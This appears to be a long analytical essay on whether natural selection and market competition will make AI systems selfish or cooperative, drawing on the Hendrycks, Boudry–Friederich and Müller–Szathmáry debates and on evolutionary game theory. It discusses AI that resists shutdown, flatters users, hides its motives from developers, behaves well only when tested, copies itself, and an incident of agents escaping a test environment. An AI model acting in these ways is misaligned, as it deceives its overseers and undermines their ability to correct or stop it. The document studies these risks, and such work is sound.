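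The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Hendrycks' definition concerns the spread of a system's own information and doesn't require intent. He even counts a chatbot so charming that people would be outraged if anyone shut it down. By that standard GPT-4o was selfish, since its users campaigned to bring it back. Boudry and Friederich reply that one could equally say a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people by giving it floppy ears. They don't consider this strictly false, but they think it adds nothing to the ordinary explanation that people like floppy ears. A forecast of selfish AI therefore means little until someone specifies whether the AI will be charming or will resist being turned off.

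### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without such control. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely.

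In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses examples from the article by Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody tells them what to become, and they have evolved parasites and forms of deception. The newer Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still a breeding programme, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. The system does show that people can let a machine make the variants while they keep control of the criteria for choosing among them.

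#### Whether breeding keeps AI under control

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which did not affect their ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* includes a diagram of this contrast, but also says that breeding has made domestic animals more controllable. Breeders have therefore sometimes also selected for controllability, and AI developers could try to do the same.

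Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. They show that skill at a task doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a chatbot can influence the people who decide its future, so the example is weak evidence about systems that can persuade their users or act on computers.

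#### Whether many selectors are still breeders

The article's most relevant objection to the domestication view is that anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights after its release, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past its filters, which can bring back traits that the company had removed.

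Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers made their own choices about their crops, often unconsciously and with no central plan. He compares AI that keeps people hooked with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In his view, both can do a great deal of harm, but the harm comes from people's aims rather than from blind evolution. He also argues that people with different tastes will select for different traits in AI, as breeders did with dogs, which makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish.

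The answer works best when somebody wants the trait. It is less convincing for unconscious selection, where users reward a chatbot for pleasing them and nobody wants the resulting bad advice. None of these users controls the outcome, even if they are called "breeders." Many selectors may also push in the same direction. People who modify models on Hugging Face work largely independently, yet they tend to change licences in the same direction. Licences are not dispositions, but the finding shows that independent choices can go the same way if people have similar reasons for them.

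#### Whether a chatbot can have a stake in deceiving people

Another objection is that deception could prevent a breeder from recognising unsafe systems. Hendrycks had similarly warned that a selfish AI might understand how people were selecting it and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich had replied that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For deception to count as a result of Darwinian evolution, it has to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

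In the later exchange, Boudry argues that current models produce deceptive text because they have learned from human writing, and that companies train it out when they find it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over humans whether it evolved or emerged from training. But the origin of a trait matters for a forecast. Changing the data might reduce deception that comes from imitating human text, but if deception spreads because it helps models win customers, new data may help only until the next round of selection.

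Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a released model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, so it has no stake in the outcome. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures rather than on whole systems facing pressure to survive. That is too strong for commercial chatbots. OpenAI's A/B tests compare complete versions, and one that misleads people in a way they enjoy may win, in which case its behaviour helps it survive whether or not it wants to.

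#### Whether it matters that breeders see only behaviour

On 2 July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticisms as a letter, together with the reply from Müller and colleagues. Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding controlled by humans can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what the systems visibly do, and rare but catastrophic failures may not show up in tests. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that all breeders judged phenotypically until recently, and that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes.

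This is a good answer to the question of whether AI is domesticated, but it doesn't remove the risk. Suppose that a chatbot fails disastrously in one conversation in a million, and that its developer tests it with 100,000 conversations. The chance that the developer sees no failures is:

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

If the company then releases the chatbot and people have 100 million conversations with it, about 100 of those conversations will go disastrously wrong. A dog with a hidden fault usually endangers only the people around it, and its puppies may not inherit the fault, whereas every copy of a chatbot has the same fault from the first day. But a company that notices the failures can replace the chatbot far faster than a breeder can replace a breed.

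#### How close the ecosystem scenario is

The rest of the exchange is mostly about urgency. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the benefits people lose by rejecting a technology, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

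Readers of *What Does AI Want?* pointed to an incident in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. One commenter thought the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident weakens any claim that developers fully control their systems. But to be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, the systems must also control their own reproduction, and to evolve, they would have to produce varied successors that inherit their traits.

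In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable criteria. They would check whether a system can copy itself, preserve changes, produce new variants, face selection and reach outside resources. They count engagement and market performance as possible sources of selection, so a commercial chatbot can be under selection even while its developer does all the copying and modifying. They contrast such "episodically updated" systems with populations of persistent agents that can change and be selected. They also want developers of powerful agents to record which prompts, memories and models came from which others, and those records would also help measure selection.

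### Which disagreements change the forecast

Whether to call retuning "selection" is partly a choice of words. Boudry and Friederich call the question of whether natural selection includes breeding a "merely verbal dispute". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* entry, terms such as "transmission" and even "evolution" are so loose when applied to culture that researchers can fill in the analogy with biology in different ways. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends "on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". People who disagree about these two things will make different forecasts even if they agree on every definition.

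The table compares what would happen under three kinds of control.

| | A developer with a free choice | A developer forced by competition | Models that copy themselves unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helps a trait to spread | The developer wants it | It wins or keeps customers | It leads to more copies |
| Flattery | Spreads if the developer wants it or misses it | Spreads if customers stay for it | Spreads if it gets people to provide computers or access |
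| Resisting shutdown | Disappears if the developer detects it | Usually disappears, since few customers want it | Spreads |
| Breaking safety rules | Depends on the developer's values | Spreads if it pays and penalties are weak | Spreads if it helps models to copy themselves |

A developer under competitive pressure would produce some, but not all, of the traits that blind selection would. Flattery could spread in both cases. Resistance to shutdown, however, is much more useful to a model that copies itself than to one that a company rents out, because most customers want software they can turn off. Hendrycks describes a commercial route to something similar, in which a customer's work comes to depend so heavily on a product that removing it is impractical. But a product can be hard to replace without having any tendency to resist its operators.

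Most developers probably have some freedom to choose their chatbots' dispositions, but not complete freedom. Suppose a company would accept losing up to 3 per cent of its users to keep its chatbot honest. If honesty loses it 1 per cent, its values decide the matter. If a more flattering rival appears and the loss rises to 8 per cent, the company makes its chatbot less honest. Hendrycks' argument becomes stronger as competition increases that loss, and weaker if regulation or customers' own preferences reduce it. The outcome depends on how much success companies will sacrifice for a disposition they prefer, and outsiders rarely know that figure.

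Competition can also change chatbots without any selection between them. Suppose every company makes its chatbot more flattering in the same week, only because it fears losing users to a more flattering rival. No users switch, so if the units are lineages, the entire change falls in the Price equation's transmission term. Hendrycks could reasonably attribute this change to competition, and Boudry and Friederich to a decision by breeders.

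These companies would be responding to a prediction, which could be wrong. If people enjoy flattery for a month but later leave because of the bad advice, the loss of users would favour honest chatbots in the long run. Developers who judge their chatbots by a week of ratings would still select for flattery. In that case, selection by developers under competitive pressure and slower selection by the market would push chatbots' tendency to flatter in opposite directions.

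## The evolutionary-stability argument for shared values

Value convergence is the claim that advanced agents with different origins come to hold similar values. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, such as an animal, a company or an AI system that negotiates for its user. One argument for value convergence has five steps:

1. Cooperation pays among agents who expect to meet again, because they can stop helping a partner who cheats.
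2. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake is a more reliable partner than one that cooperates only while it pays, so others prefer to deal with it.
3. Such agents gain more resources, users or copies, and selection makes them more common.
4. Once they are common they resist invasion, because a rare cheat does worse than they do.
5. Lineages with different origins face the same pressures, so they end up with similar values.

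Suppose AI agents negotiate contracts for their users and refuse to deal with any agent that has lied to them. Honest agents would get better deals, and more people would choose them. A dishonest newcomer would soon run out of partners.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of these steps were first worked out for people. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played a cooperation game against each other. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its partner's previous move. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others of the same kind, as long as people can partly see what kind of person they are dealing with. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert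 Frank (not the Frank who wrote about the Price equation) argued that emotions play this role, and that guilt makes a person a good partner because it is hard to fake. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary models in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) to explain how norms of fairness could spread without anyone reasoning their way to them.

In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall applied an early version of this argument to AI. Hall thinks human moral codes evolved because societies that followed them prospered, and expected AI systems to evolve consciences too, "over the long run". Many AI societies would first die off because they wasted their time fighting, while those that had randomly picked up sound morals would thrive. Hall urged people to build consciences into machines rather than wait for this to happen. Hall also compared moral codes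 to species that fit different niches, so this version of the argument implies similar values rather than identical ones.

In a later talk, Hall said that as long as engineers choose which designs to copy, machines evolve mainly to work better. Once AI systems help design their successors, those that promote their own ideas will have an advantage, and self-interest will spread. Hall expects cooperation to grow out of that self-interest through a "Moral Ladder". In tournaments like Axelrod's, the successful strategy is often slightly nicer than the population around it. Each success makes the population nicer, which allows an even nicer strategy to succeed.

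Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that AI systems that meet the conditions for evolution will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. A forager with more food than she can eat loses little by sharing it, and the neighbour she saves may feed her after a bad day. Vallstrom therefore expects cooperation to increase with wealth, among AI systems as well as people. The human evidence is mixed. Vallstrom cites surveys in which attitudes became more tolerant as countries grew richer, but also experiments in which people with more money to divide offered a smaller share of it.

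In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral norms to the streamlined bodies that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. Sekatskaya expects AI to converge on human-friendly norms only if it lives among agents for whom cooperation remains mutually beneficial.

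Convergence could also happen without cooperation. The forum post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* disputes the view that an intelligent agent can have almost any goal. It argues that selection leaves every agent with the single goal of existing in a competitive world. Agents with only this goal would share the same values but might still fight each other.

### What "evolutionarily stable" means

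Step 4 relies on a concept that the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price, the author of the Price equation, introduced in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative through selection. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to an agent that plays A against a partner that plays B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, one of these conditions holds:

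- E(A, A) > E(B, A)
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B)

When B is rare, nearly every agent's partner plays A. Under the first condition, B does worse than A against those partners. If A and B do equally well against them, the rare meetings with B determine which does better overall, and the second condition requires A to do better than B in those meetings.

Biologists often model how strategies spread with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average:

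dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is strategy i's share of the population, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes, fᵢ is the strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) explains that such models treat payoffs as reproductive fitness, and that the equations usually describe infinite populations. Chance also matters in a finite population, and the chatbot market has only a few large lineages.

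In this model, only each strategy's share of the population changes. An agent's successors play exactly the same strategy, so the transmission term in the Price equation is zero and the selection term accounts for all the change.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

Axelrod's programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In a single round, an agent does better by defecting, whatever its partner does.

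The result can change if the agents may meet again. Let w be the chance of another round after each one. Consider an unforgiving cooperator, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. Two unforgiving cooperators get 3 points in every round. A constant defector gets 5 points from an unforgiving cooperator in the first round and 1 in every later round. Their expected totals are:

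- unforgiving cooperator: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)
- constant defector: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

The cooperator's total is larger when 3 > 5 − 4w, that is, when w is above one half. The table gives the expected totals for w = 0.8, at which a match lasts five rounds on average. Each row shows what one strategy earns against the partner named at the top of each column.

| | Unforgiving cooperator | Constant defector | Unconditional cooperator |
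|---|---|---|---|
| Unforgiving cooperator | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Constant defector | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Neither a rare defector among unforgiving cooperators nor a rare unforgiving cooperator among defectors can spread. The defector gets 9 points while the cooperators around it get 15, and the cooperator gets 4 while the defectors around it get 5. If agents meet at random, unforgiving cooperators increase only if they already make up more than a seventh of the population. This is the weak point of the Moral Ladder, and Hall acknowledges that nicer strategies from later in the series would be "eaten alive" in an earlier population. Hall answers that the nicer agents find each other. In this example, if only a tenth of the unforgiving cooperators' meetings were with their own kind, they would average 5.1 points, which is enough to spread among defectors.

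Unforgiving cooperators can't keep out unconditional cooperators, which never retaliate. Both get 15 points against either type, so neither condition for stability holds, and the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance. Once they exceed 37.5 per cent of the population, a rare defector gets more than 15 points and can invade. In 1987 the biologists Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved more generally that if future rounds are likely enough, no strategy without a random element is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For any such strategy, there are others that behave identically when paired with it and differ only in situations that never come up.

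Boyd showed two years later that occasional mistakes can restore stability, because they bring about those situations. But mistakes also end cooperation between unforgiving agents. If each agent accidentally defects in 1 per cent of rounds, only about 37 per cent of pairs will still be cooperating after 50 rounds. Strategies that can resume cooperation after a mistake do better.

Two stable populations can have different norms. Skyrms simulated agents who each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole cake. From random starting mixtures, the population came to demand equal shares about 62 per cent of the time. Otherwise it became a mixture of greedy and modest agents. AI systems can differ too. Vallstrom cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only weakly and GPT-4o failed to cooperate. According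 to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), some language models respond much more than others to selection for cooperation. Both findings are a problem for step 5 because they suggest that the same pressure can lead to different results in lineages with different origins.

### From behaviour to values

The repeated game explains why an agent might cooperate, but not why it would value cooperation. A purely selfish agent would also cooperate with an unforgiving partner if another round was likely, but it would defect in any round it knew was the last.

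In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a way to model how values evolve. Preferences determine how agents behave, behaviour determines what resources they gain, and resources determine which preferences spread. Suppose an agent feels guilty about cheating a cooperative partner, and the guilt is as unpleasant as losing 3 points. Cheating for 5 points then feels worth only 2, so the agent prefers to cooperate for 3. The guilt can affect the agent's resources only by changing how it acts and how others treat it. Güth and Yaari assumed that agents can see each other's preferences, and found that a preference for reciprocity could survive even though acting on it sometimes reduced an agent's resources.

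Much depends on that assumption, as Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in a single round of this game means mutual cooperation. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could get more resources by changing only its own action. In a single round, that means mutual defection. Dekel and colleagues also found that even a slight chance of seeing a partner's preferences can undermine an inefficient outcome, because a few newcomers can cooperate when they recognise each other and otherwise behave like everyone else.

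Recognition is less useful if defectors can pass as cooperators. Suppose that agents with a conscience always recognise each other, but mistake a defector for one of their own with probability e. They cooperate with anyone they think has a conscience and defect against everyone else. In a single round, a rare defector among them gets 1 + 4e points on average, while they get 3. They can therefore keep defectors out only if e is below one half. To spread among defectors, they must already make up a share of the population greater than:

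e / (2 − 3e)

This is 6 per cent if defectors fool them one time in ten, and 50 per cent if defectors fool them four times in ten.

AI systems might be able to prove that they are trustworthy more easily than people can. Hall suggests that an AI could publish its utility function, the part of its program that specifies its goals. Current chatbots have no such part, only billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret. Publishing the weights would let others test a chatbot, but an untrustworthy chatbot might detect the test and behave well during it.

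Hall's talk also gives a reason for honesty that doesn't require readable values. According to Hall, an agent surrounded by intelligent observers is more likely to be caught cheating, so one that plans far ahead will be honest. This would produce good behaviour in most situations, but the agent would still cheat if it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that selection can favour partly moral preferences even if nobody can see them. An agent in their model maximises:

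(1 − κ) × (its payoff, given what its partner does) + κ × (its payoff if its partner did the same as it does)

The number κ (kappa) measures how moral the agent is. With κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and with κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everybody did it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with κ above one half cooperates whether or not its partner does. Selection favours a κ equal to the population's assortativity, which is roughly how much more often agents meet their own kind than they would by chance.

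AI agents would therefore evolve to be quite moral if they mostly work with copies of themselves, but nearly selfish if they mostly negotiate with rival companies' products. The theory predicts similar values only for lineages that interact with similar partners.

Agents that can rewrite themselves raise a further problem. Sekatskaya points out that an AI with control of its own servers could delete its moral sense, and asks why it would not do so once it no longer needed people. She replies by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake, unlike one that cooperates only for gain, has a similar reason to keep that value. But this explains only why the agent would keep the value, which some earlier process must already have produced.

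### Hendrycks' opposite conclusion

Hendrycks starts from much the same theory but predicts selfish AI. He argues, following Maynard Smith, that universal altruism is not evolutionarily stable because agents evolve to exploit generosity. The table above supports this, since a defector among unconditional cooperators gets 25 points while they get 15. Conditional cooperation is harder to exploit, so Hendrycks also has to explain why the mechanisms that support it among people would not protect people from AI.

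Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks writes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because we have little to gain from them, and that AI systems far more capable than us would see us similarly. The repeated game can illustrate this. If R is what an agent gets when both sides cooperate, and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperation with an unforgiving partner pays when:

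w > (5 − R) / 4

With R = 3, the chance of another round must be above 50 per cent to sustain cooperation. If working with people is worth only 1.5 points to an AI, the chance must be above 87.5 per cent. If it is worth less than the 1 point the AI gets without cooperation, cooperation cannot be sustained even when another round is certain.

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it does so when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, is greater than the loss to the helper. Hendrycks notes that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems. If AI systems evolved to favour their kin, they would favour each other over people. Group selection has the same drawback unless groups of people and AI systems outperform groups of AI systems alone. Cooperation within groups also often goes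 with hostility between groups.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would reason their way to morality. This would protect people only if moral claims can be true and discoverable through reason, the true ones are good for humans, and AI systems choose to act on them. Hendrycks thinks each condition might hold but that relying on all three would be reckless.

Hendrycks accepts that AI systems may cooperate with one another. Steps 1 to 5 could therefore all be correct and still lead to a bad result for people, if AI systems came to share values that applied only to AI systems. This would happen at a later stage, since today's models depend on people for their computers, electricity and customers. He is more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain cheats, but people would have to design these deliberately.

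### What both forecasts assume

Hendrycks' conclusion requires two premises, that natural selection favours selfishness and that selection may be a dominant force in AI development. Defenders of the five steps reject the first premise but need the second, because retuning can outweigh selection, as it can with flattery. Retuning could make AI systems less cooperative even if selection favours cooperation. It could also prove Hendrycks' forecast wrong by making them more cooperative.

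Optimists and pessimists could both use arguments that don't involve selection. Sekatskaya suggests that if objective moral truths exist, AI might discover them as it discovers theorems. Pessimists could appeal to instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich distinguish from Hendrycks' argument. This is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Neither argument would show that cooperative values are evolutionarily stable.

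The stability argument itself depends on four assumptions:

- *Payoff drives reproduction.* The replicator equation makes a strategy spread in proportion to its advantage in the game. For chatbots, cooperating well would have to bring a lineage more users, copies or successors.
- *Variants are rare and undirected.* Maynard Smith and Price tested a common strategy against an alternative that starts with a tiny share. In the example with w = 0.8, unforgiving cooperators recover from any invasion by fewer than six-sevenths of the population, but lose to a larger one. New variants must also not lean consistently towards defection, or they could replace cooperators faster than selection removed the defectors.
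- *The game stays fixed.* The threshold of one half applies only to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a lone defector got 9 points instead of 5, the chance of another round would have to be above three quarters.
- *There is time to settle.* Suppose that 10 per cent of the population in the same example are defectors, and that each agent's number of successors is proportional to its points. Selection would cut the defectors to 0.1 per cent in about ten generations. If every agent also got 100 points for reasons unrelated to the game, this would take about 90.

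At two releases a year, ten generations would take 5 years and 90 would take 45. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this pace the intensity of selection, which includes how quickly users adopt or drop agents and how quickly developers replace them. Hendrycks expects self-modifying AI systems to pass through several generations in minutes, and at that speed even 90 generations would not take long.

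## What happens to stability results when developers choose the changes

The stability argument assumes that payoffs determine which lineages reproduce, that new variants are rare and undirected, that the game stays fixed, and that the population has time to settle. Retuning can break any of these assumptions. Under selection, a common strategy survives if rare alternatives get lower payoffs than it does. When developers choose the strategies, a common strategy survives only if they want to keep it, and they may replace one with high payoffs or keep one with low payoffs.

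### Directed changes in a game with two equilibria

Suppose AI agents negotiate for their users and can be open or guarded about what those users want. The table shows what the agent in each row earns. The payoffs, but not the negotiation example, come from Bergin and Lipman's *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996).

| | Open partner | Guarded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Open agent | 8 | 0 |
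| Guarded agent | 4 | 6 |

Both strategies are evolutionarily stable. Among open agents, an open agent earns 8 and a guarded newcomer earns 4. Among guarded agents, a guarded agent earns 6 and an open newcomer earns nothing. Everyone would be better off if all the agents were open, but open agents earn more than guarded ones only while fewer than 40 per cent of agents are guarded. Evolutionary stability therefore doesn't determine which strategy will prevail, because that depends on the share of agents that are guarded at the start.

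Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that mutations can narrow down the possible outcomes if they never stop. Take ten agents, each of which normally chooses whatever would have paid best against the others in the previous round. With a small probability, the mutation rate, an agent does the opposite. An open population tips over if four agents turn guarded in the same round, but a guarded population tips over only if seven turn open. If the mutation rate is 1 per cent, the approximate chances in any round are:

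- leaving the open state: 210 × 0.01⁴, or 2 in a million
- leaving the guarded state: 120 × 0.01⁷, or 1 in a trillion

There are 210 ways to pick four agents out of ten and 120 ways to pick seven. The population spends nearly all its time in the guarded state, even though everyone earns less there.

Bergin and Lipman question the assumption that the mutation rate is the same in both states. Economists often interpret mutations as experiments, and agents who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. Guarded agents might try openness in the hope of earning 8 instead of 6. The next table shows what happens to the ten agents when the rates differ.

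| Mutation rate when most are open | Mutation rate when most are guarded | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Guarded, almost always |
| 0.01% | 1% | Open, about 98% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | Guarded, about 95% |

In the second row, open agents experiment a hundred times less often than guarded ones, and openness wins. The third row keeps the same ratio but makes both rates ten times smaller, and guardedness wins again. Bergin and Lipman explain that a fixed ratio between the rates doesn't affect the outcome once both are small enough. The prediction reverses for good only if the rate among open agents shrinks faster than the rate among guarded ones. They prove that if rates can vary freely between states, every long-run outcome that was possible without mutations will result from some choice of rates. The reliability of a prediction based on mutations therefore depends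 on how well we can account for where the mutations come from.

For chatbots, developers' preferences can provide that account. When every agent is open, the only possible change is towards guardedness, so developers who dislike guarded agents will rarely make it. They will often make the opposite change, from guarded to open. This bias in retuning acts like a mutation rate that depends on the population's current state, and it can determine which of two stable strategies becomes common.

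The model's timescale is a bigger problem. With both mutation rates at 1 per cent, an open population would last about 500,000 rounds on average, or more than 100,000 years at one round per quarter. It lasts that long because it tips only when four of its ten agents mutate at once, which is rare when they mutate independently. But a developer can change every copy of its model in one release. A company whose model ran 46 per cent of all agents, roughly ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users, could tip an open population into guardedness with a single release. It could not tip the population back by itself, since that would take more than 60 per cent. Guardedness is still the more robust state, as in the model with equal mutation rates, but its robustness now depends on how large a share of the market one decision can change.

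The same applies to the unforgiving cooperators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The six-sevenths threshold from the earlier example protects them against rare mutants and against any single company with a smaller share, but not against all the large companies retuning their agents in the same direction at about the same time.

Developers can also build invaders that would seldom arise by chance. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants that behave like everyone else towards the existing population but cooperate efficiently with one another. In the negotiation game, such an agent would be guarded with strangers, earning 6, and open with its own kind, earning 8, so it could spread even from a tiny share of the population. The paper suggests that the difficulty of learning and carrying out complicated strategies may limit such invaders.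 But a developer could design the strategy once and copy it to millions of agents, though it would work only if they could reliably recognise each other.

### Choosing an agent's aims to influence rivals

Unlike natural selection, a developer can anticipate how a rival will respond. Economists have studied one use of this foresight, called strategic delegation. A principal, such as a firm's owner, gives an agent, such as a manager, aims that differ from the principal's own, because of how rivals will react to those aims.

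In the model of Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, two owners care only about profit. Each first decides what to reward a manager for:

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

The managers then learn each other's incentives and decide how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises. A manager whose α is below 1 gives some weight to revenue and so produces more than one who cares only about profit. The rival's manager expects this and produces less.

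In this example, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give an equilibrium α of 0.7. The table lists firm 1's profit, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 rewards profit only | Firm 2 uses α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 rewards profit only | 400 and 400 | 256 and 448 |
| Firm 1 uses α = 0.7 | 448 and 256 | 288 and 288 |

Each owner earns more by distorting their manager's aims, whatever the other owner does, but when both do it, both earn less than if neither had. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52.

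The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities, one firm's higher price encourages the other to raise its own. Fershtman and Judd show that owners therefore discourage their managers from chasing sales, and both firms charge more and earn more at their customers' expense. The size of the distortion depends on the number of firms. A monopoly has none, because it has no rival to influence. In the quantity example, the weight on revenue is 30 per cent with two firms, 13 per cent with ten and 3 per cent with fifty.

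An AI company whose agents bargained with a rival's agents could use the same method, training its own to be more stubborn than their users would be so that the other side gave way more often. This works only if the rival's agents can recognise the stubbornness and expect it to last. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers' contracts last a long time. A developer that can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, or roll back a model as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, will find it harder to convince anyone that its agents' aims are fixed. Publishing the weights might make the commitment more believable, since the company can't recall downloaded copies.

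#### Where evolving preferences lead

Selection can produce similar distortions without anyone planning them. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) explains that a bias affects its owner's payoff directly, through the owner's actions, and indirectly, through other people's responses. A slight bias barely reduces the payoff directly, because an action close to the best one earns nearly as much, and the indirect benefit can be much larger than that loss.

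In the example of the two firms, suppose that both managers pursue profit, and firm 1 then sets α at 0.95. If firm 2 kept its output the same, firm 1's profit would fall from 400 to 399. But firm 2's manager responds by producing less, and firm 1's profit rises to 412. A companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), shows that some degree of distortion in an agent's preferences benefits that agent in almost every game. So if others can see an agent's preferences, selection will not generally produce agents that simply maximise their own payoffs.

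Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, compared the two processes directly, and at first sight their results suggest that foresight and selection lead to different places. In their evolutionary version, sellers can inherit a liking for sales as such, but their reproductive success depends on profit. The price is 1 minus total sales, and c measures how steeply production costs rise. The only evolutionarily stable liking for sales is:

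1 / (5 + 5c + c²)

With c = 1, each seller acts as if every unit sold brought in an extra 1/11, and sells 9 per cent more than a profit-maximiser would. In the delegation version, owners hire agents to do the selling, and the market outcome is the same as with profit-maximising firms.

This difference comes from the contracts. Dufwenberg and Güth's owners pay agents for each unit sold and leave them to bear the production costs. An agent's best output then depends only on that agent's own pay, so neither agent reacts to the other, and an owner cannot use the contract to influence the rival's agent. Fershtman and Judd's managers do react to each other. Giving one of them a 30 per cent weight on revenue is equivalent to telling the manager to ignore 12 of the 40 that each unit costs. A seller who had evolved to get satisfaction worth 12 from each sale would behave the same way. That preference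 would be evolutionarily stable, because no other level of satisfaction would earn more profit against a rival who had it. Planning owners and blind selection therefore reach the same result in this example. The later version of Dufwenberg and Güth's study, *Indirect evolution vs. strategic delegation*, examines when the two approaches lead to similar outcomes.

Delegation and evolution also lead to the same result when aims are hidden. If rivals can't see what a seller or an agent has been rewarded for, distorting that reward can't influence them. Dufwenberg and Güth find that both processes then produce ordinary profit-maximising behaviour. For AI agents, whether other agents can see their aims may therefore matter more than whether developers or markets choose those aims.

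### Following profit one step at a time

Developers can reach these equilibria without knowing any game theory. In best-response dynamics, each player repeatedly switches to whatever does best against the others' current choices. Suppose both owners in the example start by rewarding only profit, and each then keeps choosing the best α against the other's latest choice. The weight on profit goes from 100 per cent to 62.5, then 71.9, 69.5 and 70.1, and soon settles at 70.

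Biologists use a related model, adaptive dynamics, for traits that change in small steps. They ask whether a variant with slightly more of a trait would do better or worse than the rest of the population, and move the trait in the better direction:

rate of change = k × (how much a variant's payoff rises with slightly more of the trait)

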